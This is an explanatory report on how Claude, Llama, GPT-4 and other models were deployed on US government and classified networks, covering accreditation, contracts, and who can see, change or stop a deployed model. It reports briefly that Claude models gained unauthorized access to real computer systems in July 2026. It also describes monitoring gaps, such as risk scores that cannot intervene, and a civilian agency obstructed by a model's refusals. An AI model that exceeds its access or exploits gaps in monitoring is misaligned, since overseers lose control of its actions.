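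Palantir's AWS Marketplace listing, *Palantir FedStart*, says the service can cut the wait for that authority "from years to months or even weeks". Palantir's brochure *The Future of GovTech* (2023) lists the costs a company using FedStart avoids, such as consultants, outside auditors and engineers to build compliance tools, but gives no amounts. Palantir negotiates FedStart's price privately, so outsiders can't work out the net saving.

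Independent figures are scarce. The newsletter Nexan Insights' *Breaking Down Palantir's FedStart* argues that FedStart turns an upfront compliance cost into a shared running cost, which is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much companies save. Palantir's comparison with "years" looks outdated for civilian work because FedRAMP's own reviews became much faster in 2025. A company that applies alone still has to build a compliant system first, and FedStart probably now saves the most time at that step.

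### The April 2025 agreement on Claude

In April 2025 Palantir announced that Anthropic would offer Claude for Enterprise, its application for office work such as writing and data analysis, through FedStart. The partners planned to offer it at FedRAMP High and Level 5, and to reach millions of federal employees "in the coming months". Google Cloud would host the application, and the model behind it could run on either Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart* (Palmer, 2025) describes Anthropic as the first company to use FedStart on Google Cloud. FedScoop noted that Anthropic had earlier expressed interest in its own FedRAMP authorization but was relying on a partner's in the meantime.

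The 2025 agreement covered Anthropic's own application, and only for unclassified work. At the secret level, Palantir's AIP connects users to Claude in a separate environment, under the arrangement the companies announced in November 2024.

The application went into service at FedRAMP High under the name Claude for Government. By August 2025 Anthropic was offering it to agencies for $1, according to its announcement *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government*. A purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft limited the offer to civilian, judicial and legislative bodies. The offer came about four months after the agreement, which fits Palantir's claim of "months", though the companies may have started preparing before April.

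Claude for Government had not received the planned Level 5 authorization by late 2026. Anthropic states that the product is not a Level 5 environment, although Carahsoft's *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector* advertised it as one. Anthropic is the better source because it would have no reason to understate its own product's authorization.

The hosting may help explain the shortfall, because an application can't inherit a level that one of its underlying services lacks. Google described its infrastructure as accredited for Level 5, but Claude on Vertex AI was approved only for Level 2 that April, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025). Claude was approved for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025 through Bedrock in Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). That approval did not depend on FedStart.

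Claude for Government also shows how the parties divide responsibility. The application runs on the employee's computer and sends requests to a model inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary. The agency connects its own login system and decides which websites the software may reach. Conversations stay on the employee's computer, and Anthropic's service records only metadata about each request, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*.

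This protects sensitive material, but it also prevents Anthropic from seeing when Claude makes a mistake, so the agency has to notice mistakes itself. The agency can collect basic records centrally, such as which tool Claude used and whether the user approved it, but the application's own audit log stays on the user's computer.

### Benefits and shared risks

Small companies benefit most from an arrangement like FedStart. Tangram Flex, which makes tools for designing software systems, used it to meet the Level 5 requirements, according to the company's *Tangram Pro™ Leverages Palantir’s FedStart Infrastructure* (2024). Virtualitics, which sells AI software for assessing military readiness, joined in June 2025 to reach the same level, according to Intelligence Community News' *Virtualitics joins Palantir’s FedStart program*. Without FedStart, both companies would have had to meet Level 5's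 rules on hardware, staff and network connections themselves.

The shared safeguards may also be better than a small company could build. Palantir regularly destroys and replaces the machines in its environments, so an intruder who breaks into one soon loses access to it. It runs the same base layer on customers' premises and on the Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle clouds, with "identical operational characteristics", according to Palantir's *The Rubix substrate*.

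Because of that uniformity, a flaw in the base layer could also expose Palantir's own products and many hosted products at once, whichever cloud they use. The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud showed that a single fault in a shared service can have wide effects. A fix would spread just as widely, and Palantir could probably deliver it faster than dozens of small companies working separately, so the danger is greatest before anyone notices the flaw.

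Companies that run software under Palantir's accreditation also depend on it commercially. Palantir sets their price, runs the environment that hosts their software and sells its own software to the same agencies, so it may compete with them. If the government suspended Palantir's authorization, these companies would lose the basis for their own. Anthropic has some protection because Amazon and Google also offer Claude to agencies, but a small company that adapted its product to FedStart may have no other way to reach them.

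Palantir's February 2026 authorization goes further, covering equipment ranging from a data center to a small computer in the back of a vehicle. Every customer inherits the same package, which Palantir says eliminates the need to assess the software's security controls separately at each site. Each command still has to review its own equipment and users, because a vehicle can be captured.

### The Army's memo on a battlefield prototype

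In July 2025 the Army awarded the defense company Anduril about $100 million to prototype Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported.

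On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" and saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. According to a summary in Particle.news, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, any authorized user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of what users did, and several third-party applications had severe vulnerabilities. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

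Anduril said the memo's description of the system was out of date. Palantir said the problems were fixed immediately and that none were in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most had been resolved within days or weeks, though one application still needed work.

These replies don't contradict the memo, which described an early prototype. Palantir's platform could have been secure while the applications on it were not. Palantir's reply is less relevant to the missing logs and open access to data, which were faults of the whole system. Chiulli was assessing NGC2, not FedStart, so the memo isn't evidence of a flaw in Palantir's accredited cloud. It does show that putting several companies' software on a common platform can leave basic controls missing if nobody checks the combined system.

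The Army kept the program and expanded the prototype through exercises with two divisions, and by 2026 its leaders considered it ready to scale, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. The Army also changed how it checks the software. By August 2026 every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the system, an Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Security teams kept scanning the applications in use.

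## How Claude was installed at the secret level and who controls it there

Claude became available in Palantir's secret-level environment in early November 2024, about two years after that environment received its Level 6 accreditation. Palantir offered the models to users of its own software, AIP, so FedStart was not involved.

### What the companies announced

Anthropic and Palantir's announcement covered the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 model families. Each family contained models of different sizes, speeds and prices, and the companies did not specify which ones they had installed. The omission matters because the smallest Claude 3 model, Haiku, was noticeably worse at difficult questions than the largest, Opus.

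Inside Palantir's environment, AIP sends users' requests to SageMaker, the Amazon service that loads a model onto machines and keeps it running. A SageMaker customer rents particular machines, places a model on them and decides when to start and stop them. If the secret version of SageMaker works like the commercial one, whoever holds the Amazon account (probably Palantir) decides whether Claude is running. Amazon also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, which gives customers less control because Amazon manages the machines, runs each model for many customers and charges them for the tokens they use.

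The companies suggested only broad uses. Agencies could process large amounts of data quickly, look for patterns, review documents and make better-informed decisions under time pressure, "while preserving their decision-making authorities". That phrase concerns the legal powers of officials and puts no technical limit on what an agency may connect the model to.

Claude had become accessible in AIP "earlier this month", before the companies announced the system. They named no customer and gave no price, although the legal notice at the end of their press release mentions "the amount and the terms of the contract". They also did not disclose how many people could use the model, which chips it ran on or which official had granted an authority to operate.

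Anthropic had practical reasons to work through Palantir. Axios observed at the time that companies familiar with government contracting had an advantage as agencies rushed to adopt AI. Palantir and Amazon had also met the requirements for Level 6.

### Earlier government use of Claude

In the announcement, Palantir's Shyam Sankar called his company "the first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments". Anthropic dates its classified work earlier. In June 2024 it made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in GovCloud and in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies, according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The marketplace is a catalogue of software that the agencies can run on their classified cloud. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had "supported American warfighters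 since June 2024".

The two accounts may be compatible. A catalogue listing lets an agency obtain a model but doesn't show that any agency did, and Sankar may not have counted Amazon as an "industry partner". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found only that intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Some classified use may therefore have begun months before Palantir's, but the November announcement is the earliest to describe a specific secret-level system running Claude.

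An agency with its own account in Amazon's Secret or Top Secret regions, the parts of Amazon's cloud reserved for classified data, could presumably have run Claude without Palantir. When Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, bringing its total to $8 billion, Anthropic said that government customers could use Claude in those regions through SageMaker.

### The path of a model and of a prompt

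No public document describes the whole installation. The court's findings and the 2024 announcement cover parts of it. Palantir's guides for its general product suggest how AIP handles a request, and some other steps follow from the network's isolation.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Anthropic provides the model to the Defense Department or its main contractor | Court finding |
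| Testing | The department and cloud providers test the model before the department approves it | Court finding |
| Transfer | Authorized staff move the model's files onto the secret network | Inferred from the network's isolation |
| Loading | SageMaker loads the weights into the memory of AI chips | The announcement names SageMaker; the details are inferred from its commercial version |
| Request | AIP combines the user's question with instructions and documents and sends everything to the model | Inferred from Palantir's general product |
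| Answer | The model generates text, which AIP displays or passes to another program | Inferred from Palantir's general product |
| Record | Logs of prompts and answers stay on the secret network | Inferred from the network's isolation; the court found that Anthropic cannot view prompts |

The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role in deploying models on the department's systems is "limited to providing the model". Anthropic presumably supplies both the weights and the software that runs them, since a machine on the secret network can't download missing pieces.

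Either Amazon or Palantir could have made the transfer. Palantir already had a procedure for carrying its own software to disconnected networks. Amazon offered Claude in its classified regions, so it must have had a way to get models into them. The testing could have taken place before the transfer, after it, or both.

Handing over the weights is a commercial risk for Anthropic, because anyone who copied them could run Claude without paying. Customers who rent a proprietary model through the commercial version of SageMaker can send it requests but normally can't open or copy its files. Neither company has described how the weights are protected at the secret level.

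Once the model is running, users reach it through AIP. In Palantir's general product, an application sends each request to a Palantir address and authenticates with a Palantir access token, according to Palantir's *LLM-provider compatible APIs*. The request otherwise has the same format as one sent directly to the model's developer, so programmers can move an existing tool to Palantir's platform with few changes.

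Palantir's software then forwards the request to the model, which for commercial customers may run in another company's data center. When Palantir added Claude Opus 5 to AIP in July 2026, it listed Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as hosts for customers without geographic restrictions (Palantir, 2026). On the secret network, the request has to go to the copy installed there.

Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of the past week's reports on a foreign port. AIP finds the reports that the analyst is allowed to open, adds them and standing instructions about format to the prompt, and sends the prompt to SageMaker. The model generates the summary, and AIP shows it to the analyst. In a longer workflow, AIP might pass the summary to another program that updates a map. The analyst sees only one application and may not know which model wrote the text.

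The public record does not show which logs of prompts and answers each command keeps, how long it keeps them or whether anyone reads them.

### Claude Gov and its safeguards

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through what the court called Anthropic's "partner platforms." Anthropic announced the models three months later in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, and Anthropic limited access to people who worked in classified environments. Palantir's platform was probably one of those that received Claude Gov, but neither company has published when Claude Gov replaced the Claude 3 and 3.5 models there.

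Claude Gov is easy to confuse with Claude for Government, the unclassified application that runs in Palantir's FedRAMP High environment. The court order describes Anthropic's August 2025 offer to all three branches of government as an offer of Claude Gov, but Anthropic was offering Claude for Government.

Anthropic says Claude Gov better understands intelligence and defense documents, cybersecurity data and languages that matter to national security, and that it refuses less often when a prompt contains classified information. Developers train commercial models to decline some requests, and it is reasonable for a public chatbot to decline to work with a secret document, because the document has probably leaked. On a secret network such documents are routine, so a model that refused to process them would be nearly useless.

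This tendency to refuse comes largely from training, so an administrator can't simply switch it off. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the department, describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of selected examples, which changes its weights. Claude Gov is therefore a different model from the commercial Claude of the same generation, and a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other. Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it published no refusal rates in the announcement or the complaint, so outsiders can't tell how much the model's refusals changed.

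Without such a version, Claude may refuse an agency's requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, was using a commercial Claude model that refused some of its prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but a model trained to be cautious about dangerous pathogens could easily obstruct a public health agency. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to resolve it. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or even negligent.

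The court also compared the protections on the two kinds of model.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic also trains this model, but to refuse less |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | A safeguard records risk scores for prompts and cannot intervene |
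| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |

The commercial service and Claude Gov differ most in monitoring. On the commercial service, a safeguard can sometimes intervene while a user is doing something harmful. On Claude Gov, the safeguard scores prompts for risk and stores the scores. It can't block prompts, alter answers or affect the model in any other way, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

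The court did not explain how the safeguard calculates a score, who can read it or whether anyone does. The scores may also miss the model's errors, because the court described them as scores for prompts and did not mention answers. If the analyst's harmless question about the port produced a summary with an invented ship in it, a score based on the question alone would not reveal the error. Military users routinely write about weapons and attacks, so a scoring system built around commercial ideas of harm would mark much of their normal work as risky, and reviewers might soon start ignoring the scores.

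The changes suit the Defense Department, which has its own lawyers, commanders and inspectors and does not want a supplier's software to override them. But with fewer refusals and no automatic intervention, a bad request or answer is more likely to get through unless a person catches it.

### The authorizations, clearance and contract of 2025

Claude reached the secret level about six months before it received approval for sensitive unclassified defense work. A model does not have to go through the Impact Levels in order, because each approval belongs to a hosting environment. Palantir's Level 6 environment was ready for Claude before Amazon had its Bedrock models approved at Levels 4 and 5.

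AWS first reported the unclassified approval on May 23, 2025, in *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval*. Anthropic announced it on June 11, and the court also dates it to June. The court says the government "granted Claude authorization", but AWS's notice specifically lists the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with two of Meta's Llama 3 models, as approved within Bedrock in GovCloud. It also lists several approved Bedrock features, including one for building agents and one, called Guardrails, for filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

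Both Claude models were about a year old by then. Anthropic had just released Claude 4, and wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models might follow. Users of an approved service may therefore have to work with models that commercial customers have already replaced. The delay can be shorter. In a June 2026 newsletter, AWS (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 as available in GovCloud and reported new Level 4 and 5 authorizations for models on Bedrock. Availability in GovCloud doesn't give a model those authorizations, so a command would still have to check whether Opus 4.8 had them.

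Anthropic's top secret facility clearance is a different kind of approval. Before granting one, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks who owns the company, whether foreign interests could influence it, whether its senior managers qualify for personal clearances, and whether it can protect secrets. The process assesses the company and its people, and does not require investigators to question Claude.

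One agency cleared Anthropic, DISA accredited Palantir's environment, and department officials approved particular models and systems for use. Only the approval of a particular model involved testing how it behaved. News reports tend to merge these decisions. Fortune's *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), for example, described Anthropic as the first AI company "to get approved for classified military networks".

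Individual employees needed clearances too. According to Anthropic's complaint, the government had consistently granted them, and they were still valid in March 2026, after the department had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Cleared employees help with safety because the department can discuss a classified failure with them, while without them Anthropic might hear only that something had gone wrong.

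The July 2025 agreement was Anthropic's first direct agreement with the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to the complaint. Until then, contractors such as Palantir had brought Claude into classified systems. The agreement was a prototype "other transaction", a type of contract exempt from many procurement rules so that the military can try new technology quickly. The $200 million was a ceiling, so the department could spend much less. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling.

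Anthropic said that under the agreement it would find promising uses and build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data, help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange technical insights, performance data and feedback from operations. In its complaint, the company said it had worked on identifying possible uses and that the department had told it Claude was the best option for some of them, but it mentioned no finished prototype.

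Claude had been running in Palantir's secret environment for eight months when Anthropic signed this agreement, so the $200 million did not pay for the original installation. The plan to exchange performance data may have mattered more for oversight than the money, because Anthropic had no technical means of collecting that data itself.

### Who can see, change or stop the model

The court's ruling of August 2026 is the best public source on who controls an installed Claude model. It found these facts undisputed:

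- The model is static and cannot degrade or change on its own.
- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after deployment.
- Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts.
- An update requires a new model that completely replaces the old one, after the department has tested and approved it.

The evidence came from Anthropic, mainly in sworn statements by its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic had been accused of being able to sabotage its product and had an obvious motive to deny it. But the department had strong reason to dispute that denial, and it or its contractors ran the machines and could have looked for a hidden connection.

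The government produced no such evidence. On March 17, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut off its use before or during an operation. A week later, his next declaration discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future model before delivering it. Michael had also said the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed the audit had found anything.

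In a 96-page filing in April 2026, Anthropic likewise told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks, Newsday (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch" for it.

The other parties' powers are less well documented. In the table below, the row for Anthropic comes from the court, and the other rows are inferred from the division of work and from how the commercial products operate.

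| Party | See prompts and answers | Change the model | Stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Only by supplying a new one for others to test and install | No |
| Amazon | Unclear | Could help install an approved replacement | Probably, by shutting down the machines |
| Palantir | Probably, for some cleared staff who maintain AIP | Could switch AIP to another approved model | Probably, by disabling the connection |
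| Defense Department | Yes, for authorized staff | Decides which models to approve | Yes, by ordering its contractors or users to stop |

Palantir's *Supported LLMs* lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a customer's administrators choose which families their users may call. They can also make a family available to only part of an organization, according to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*. If the secret version has the same controls, a military command could remove its users' access to Claude in minutes by changing a setting, but rebuilding the prompts and workflows that relied on it would take much longer.

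The court's finding that the model is static concerns only its weights. A Palantir engineer can still change Claude's answers by rewriting AIP's standing instructions, attaching different documents or raising the temperature. Connecting Claude to a new tool can have a much larger effect, because text that once appeared on a screen might now trigger an action.

Michael had warned that Claude might "drift", meaning that it could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The court's findings rule this out for an installed model. Its answers may still become less accurate as users ask about newer events, because it has no training data on events after a certain date. Its knowledge of a foreign military, for example, gradually goes out of date unless AIP supplies newer documents.

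Developers often update a model by training it further, so Anthropic does not always have to start from nothing. But further training produces a new set of weights, and the model's behavior may change in ways unrelated to the fault the developer wanted to fix. The department therefore can't treat an update like a small repair to ordinary software, where a programmer may change ten lines and leave everything else as it was.

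### What Anthropic cannot notice or correct

The military benefits from running a model that its developer can't reach. Anthropic can't withdraw it during an operation, whether because of a policy dispute, a business failure or a mistake at its own data centers. It also can't replace the model with a newer one overnight, as providers of commercial chatbots sometimes do. As long as the department keeps the same weights, instructions and tools, its earlier test results remain a reasonable guide to how the system will perform.

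The same isolation prevents Anthropic from noticing when Claude misbehaves. A commercial developer can look for patterns across many customers and may find that one user's odd answer is a common fault. On the secret network, only people with access to the prompts and answers could find such a pattern. They would also have to know what to look for, and the people who know the model best work at Anthropic.

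Agents make this more serious. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It began an in-depth analysis and planned an independent review. If a similar event occurred on a classified network, Anthropic could not begin such an analysis until the department told it what had happened and gave cleared employees the relevant records.

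Anthropic's own statements about Claude's military record deserve limited weight because they depend on what customers chose to tell the company. Anthropic told the court that it had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions. In February 2026 it also wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, the two restrictions it insisted on had not affected a single government mission. Both statements may well be true, but a customer might not report an error that it considers minor, wants to keep secret or never noticed.

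Correcting a fault is also slow. Suppose Claude regularly confuses two types of radar in intelligence reports. An analyst has to notice the mistake and report it, and someone has to describe it to Anthropic in a form its staff are allowed to read. Anthropic has to reproduce the error, possibly with invented examples because the original prompts are secret. It then trains and delivers a new model, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone installs it. No public source gives a typical time for this, but it would probably take weeks at best.

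Palantir and the command can act sooner. Palantir could add an instruction to AIP that tells Claude to check the radar type against a reference table, and the command could stop using Claude for that task or switch to another model. These measures might be enough for a simple confusion between radars, but they are less dependable against an unpredictable fault, since nobody can write an instruction for every case.

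Anthropic may also discover a fault through its commercial customers and warn the department. That would help if Claude Gov has the same fault, but someone would have to check because it was trained differently. The department could still decide to keep using the model, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing how often the fault occurred afterwards.

The Defense Department and its contractors are therefore responsible for monitoring the installed model. They have the prompts, the answers and, presumably, the risk scores. An analyst who already knows the subject may catch a wrong answer about a port or a radar, but the people with the most reason to ask Claude for a summary have not read the reports themselves.

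## How Llama and other models reached classified networks

On November 4, 2024, three days before the announcement about Claude, Meta opened its Llama language models to US military use. By then Microsoft had been running OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months on an isolated cloud for top secret work. In 2026 OpenAI, xAI and Google made their own agreements with the Defense Department to supply models for classified work. These arrangements differ in who holds the model's weights, who runs the machines, whose authorization applies and what the developer can see once people are using the model.

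### Open-weight models

Meta lets anyone download Llama's weights, provided they follow its acceptable use policy. The policy prohibited military, nuclear and espionage uses, according to Mobile World Live. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had since approved use by US agencies and defense contractors. Meta gave similar access to the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

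In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners for Llama, including Palantir, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Anduril, Lockheed Martin, IBM, Oracle and Scale AI. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, which builds AI software for government customers, was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Amazon and Microsoft hosted it on their secure clouds, and IBM was bringing it to data centers that agencies manage themselves. Clegg did not describe Palantir's work with Llama.

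A contractor can install Llama on a closed network without Meta's involvement by downloading the weights, carrying them across on approved storage media and running them with free software. After the download, Meta has no account or key that it could cancel. Meta gives permission through a license it offers to every user in advance, so the department does not have to negotiate for a copy as it did with Anthropic.

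Before November 2024, Meta could not have stopped a contractor from putting Llama on a military network, but it could have sued for breach of Llama's license. A large company such as Lockheed Martin was unlikely to risk a lawsuit, and the new policy removed that risk.

Anyone who has the weights can also train them further. Scale AI produced Defense Llama, a version for planning operations, assessing threats and developing responses. McKay reports in *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* that it was available only in controlled US government environments, through Scale's Donovan platform. Further training can weaken the refusals Meta built into the model, even if nobody intends it to, and Meta has no way to check the result.

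An open model still needs an accredited place to run, and the host's authorization applies to it. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* noted that Meta and Anthropic both relied on contractors to handle security and procurement requirements. Llama differs from Anthropic's models after deployment because it is open. GSA (2025), which arranged access to Llama for federal agencies in general, pointed out that open models let agencies keep full control over how they process and store data. Meta therefore learns how Llama performs on a government network only if somebody there reports it.

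The evidence that Llama ran on classified networks is less specific than the evidence for Claude. Clegg wrote that Amazon and Microsoft hosted Llama for "sensitive data", which could mean unclassified data, and he did not name a classified network. By April 2025, Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds had a service that could run open models. An agency could have installed Llama there, but Microsoft did not name one that had.

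In June 2026 Palantir introduced a system for building custom models for government agencies from Nemotron, a family of open models from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, the models can run on fully isolated networks, and agencies can train them on agency data and own the resulting weights. Agencies can also keep training a model on new data and users' feedback after it goes into service.

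This would let the department correct some faults itself. Cleared engineers could correct Nemotron using the secret reports in which a mistake occurred, whereas Anthropic might have to correct Claude without seeing them. But frequent retraining could easily outpace testing. Feedback can also make a model worse, for example if busy analysts approve confident answers without checking them.

Nvidia argues that open models are more trustworthy because independent researchers can examine them for flaws. That is an advantage for the published version, but outsiders can't examine a version that an agency has retrained on secret data. An adversary can also download the published version and search for inputs that mislead it. Some of those inputs would probably work on the retrained version too.

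### Models in a cloud provider's own service

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, so agencies can't download the model. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, installed GPT-4 on a classified cloud, where agencies send it requests through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

Manson (2024) reports in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that GPT-4 went live on Microsoft's top secret cloud on May 2, 2024. The work took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said it was on a network that only the US government could reach. Microsoft described it as the first major language model to run entirely cut off from the internet.

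Chappell also said the model was static, so it could read secret files without learning from them. Customers could still fine-tune it and connect their own data, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024).

The model was answering questions in May 2024, but the government had not yet accredited it for use. Chappell told DefenseScoop that accreditation would cover how the government deployed the tool and presented it to users. That is broader than checking locks and passwords, but Chappell did not mention testing whether the answers were correct.

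According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), the service received FedRAMP High and Levels 4 and 5 authorization in September 2024, top secret authorization in early 2025, and Level 6 authorization from DISA in early February 2025. GPT-4 had therefore been on the top secret cloud for at least eight months before officials authorized the service there.

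DISA's Level 6 decision covered the Azure OpenAI Service by name, whereas with Claude the companies had mentioned only the accreditation of the environment around the model. The Azure decision sounds closer to approval of a model, but Microsoft can offer several models through one service. Its announcement did not list the versions DISA had reviewed, so an agency could not tell from it whether anyone had examined the model it would use.

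Microsoft's announcements do not mention any access for OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot read prompts from outside because only the government can reach the network. Microsoft runs the service, so some of its cleared staff can probably see technical records, and perhaps prompts.

Palantir agreed to use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service three months before it announced that it would offer Claude. On August 8, 2024, the two companies said that Palantir would install AIP and three of its other products on Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds, where AIP would use GPT-4 and other OpenAI models for work such as logistics, contracting and planning. The products still needed government accreditation, and Fortune (2024) noted that agencies also had to decide to buy them. Shyam Sankar called Palantir the first industry partner to deploy Azure OpenAI in classified environments, and he used almost the same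 words about Claude in November.

Claude nevertheless became available at the secret level first, because Palantir's environment already had Level 6 accreditation. Microsoft's model service did not reach that level until February 2025. This sequence suggests that having an accredited environment that can host a new model can affect timing more than which developer signs first.

Amazon and Google have similar services. Amazon's is Bedrock, but it offered Claude for secret work through SageMaker. Google develops the Gemini models and runs a cloud, so it could supply and host a model without a partner, but it made no known agreement for classified use of Gemini until April 2026.

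### Direct agreements with the Defense Department

The July 2025 agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately bring those companies' models into classified work. In February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems. The department then added suppliers quickly as its dispute with Anthropic over limits on use reached a crisis point.

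xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the department use Grok in classified systems. Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the department in July how that contract differed from later ones and complained that the department had given Congress almost no details of any of them.

**OpenAI** reached its agreement with the Department of War on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI had earlier held back from classified contracts because it did not consider its safeguards ready, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract permits all lawful purposes, with some stated limits. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices, such as computers inside drones.

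OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards it runs around the model. These include classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and suspicious. OpenAI said it would run and update the classifiers itself and could independently verify that users respected its limits. It also said that engineers with security clearances would work with the government.

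If the system works as described, OpenAI can see considerably more than Anthropic, which had no access to prompts or risk scores. But OpenAI did not say whether its staff can read prompts or only see the classifiers' results, or whether a classifier can block a request. It also had a commercial reason to present its safeguards as stronger than Anthropic's. Even a good classifier would have trouble detecting violations of some legal limits, because the text of a request may not show where the data came from or whether the user has authority to search it.

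On March 2 OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. An agreement for "classified environments" can therefore exclude some of the largest users of classified information.

Fortune (2026) reported that in early March the department was still trying to bring Google's models into classified work. On April 27 Google amended its existing contract to extend Gemini to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware. The reported terms require Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this requirement with the discretion OpenAI had kept.

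Google's terms are less certain than OpenAI's because Google has not published them. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* noted that the full details are classified. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributed the wording "any lawful government purpose" to a single anonymous source in The Information. Axios had its own source for the "all lawful use" standard but relied on The Information for the point about safety settings. These reports do not establish who hosts Gemini on classified networks or whether Google can see the prompts there.

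On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with seven companies, and it added Oracle a few hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to provide resources for deploying their products at Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". DISA's scale for cloud services stops at Level 6. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

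Of the eight companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing, while OpenAI mainly provides models. Warren asked why the department had chosen Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup that, she noted, had not publicly released any model. Emil Michael called the use of open-source models "a new effort here at the department". It may have been new as a central policy, but Meta had opened Llama to defense agencies 18 months earlier.

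The announcement did not mean that all eight companies' products were running. A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details. The department did not say when the models would arrive or disclose any payments. OpenAI's and SpaceX's products were already in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Microsoft had held authorizations for its OpenAI service at the secret and top secret levels since early 2025. A newcomer such as Reflection would still need an accredited environment to run its models.

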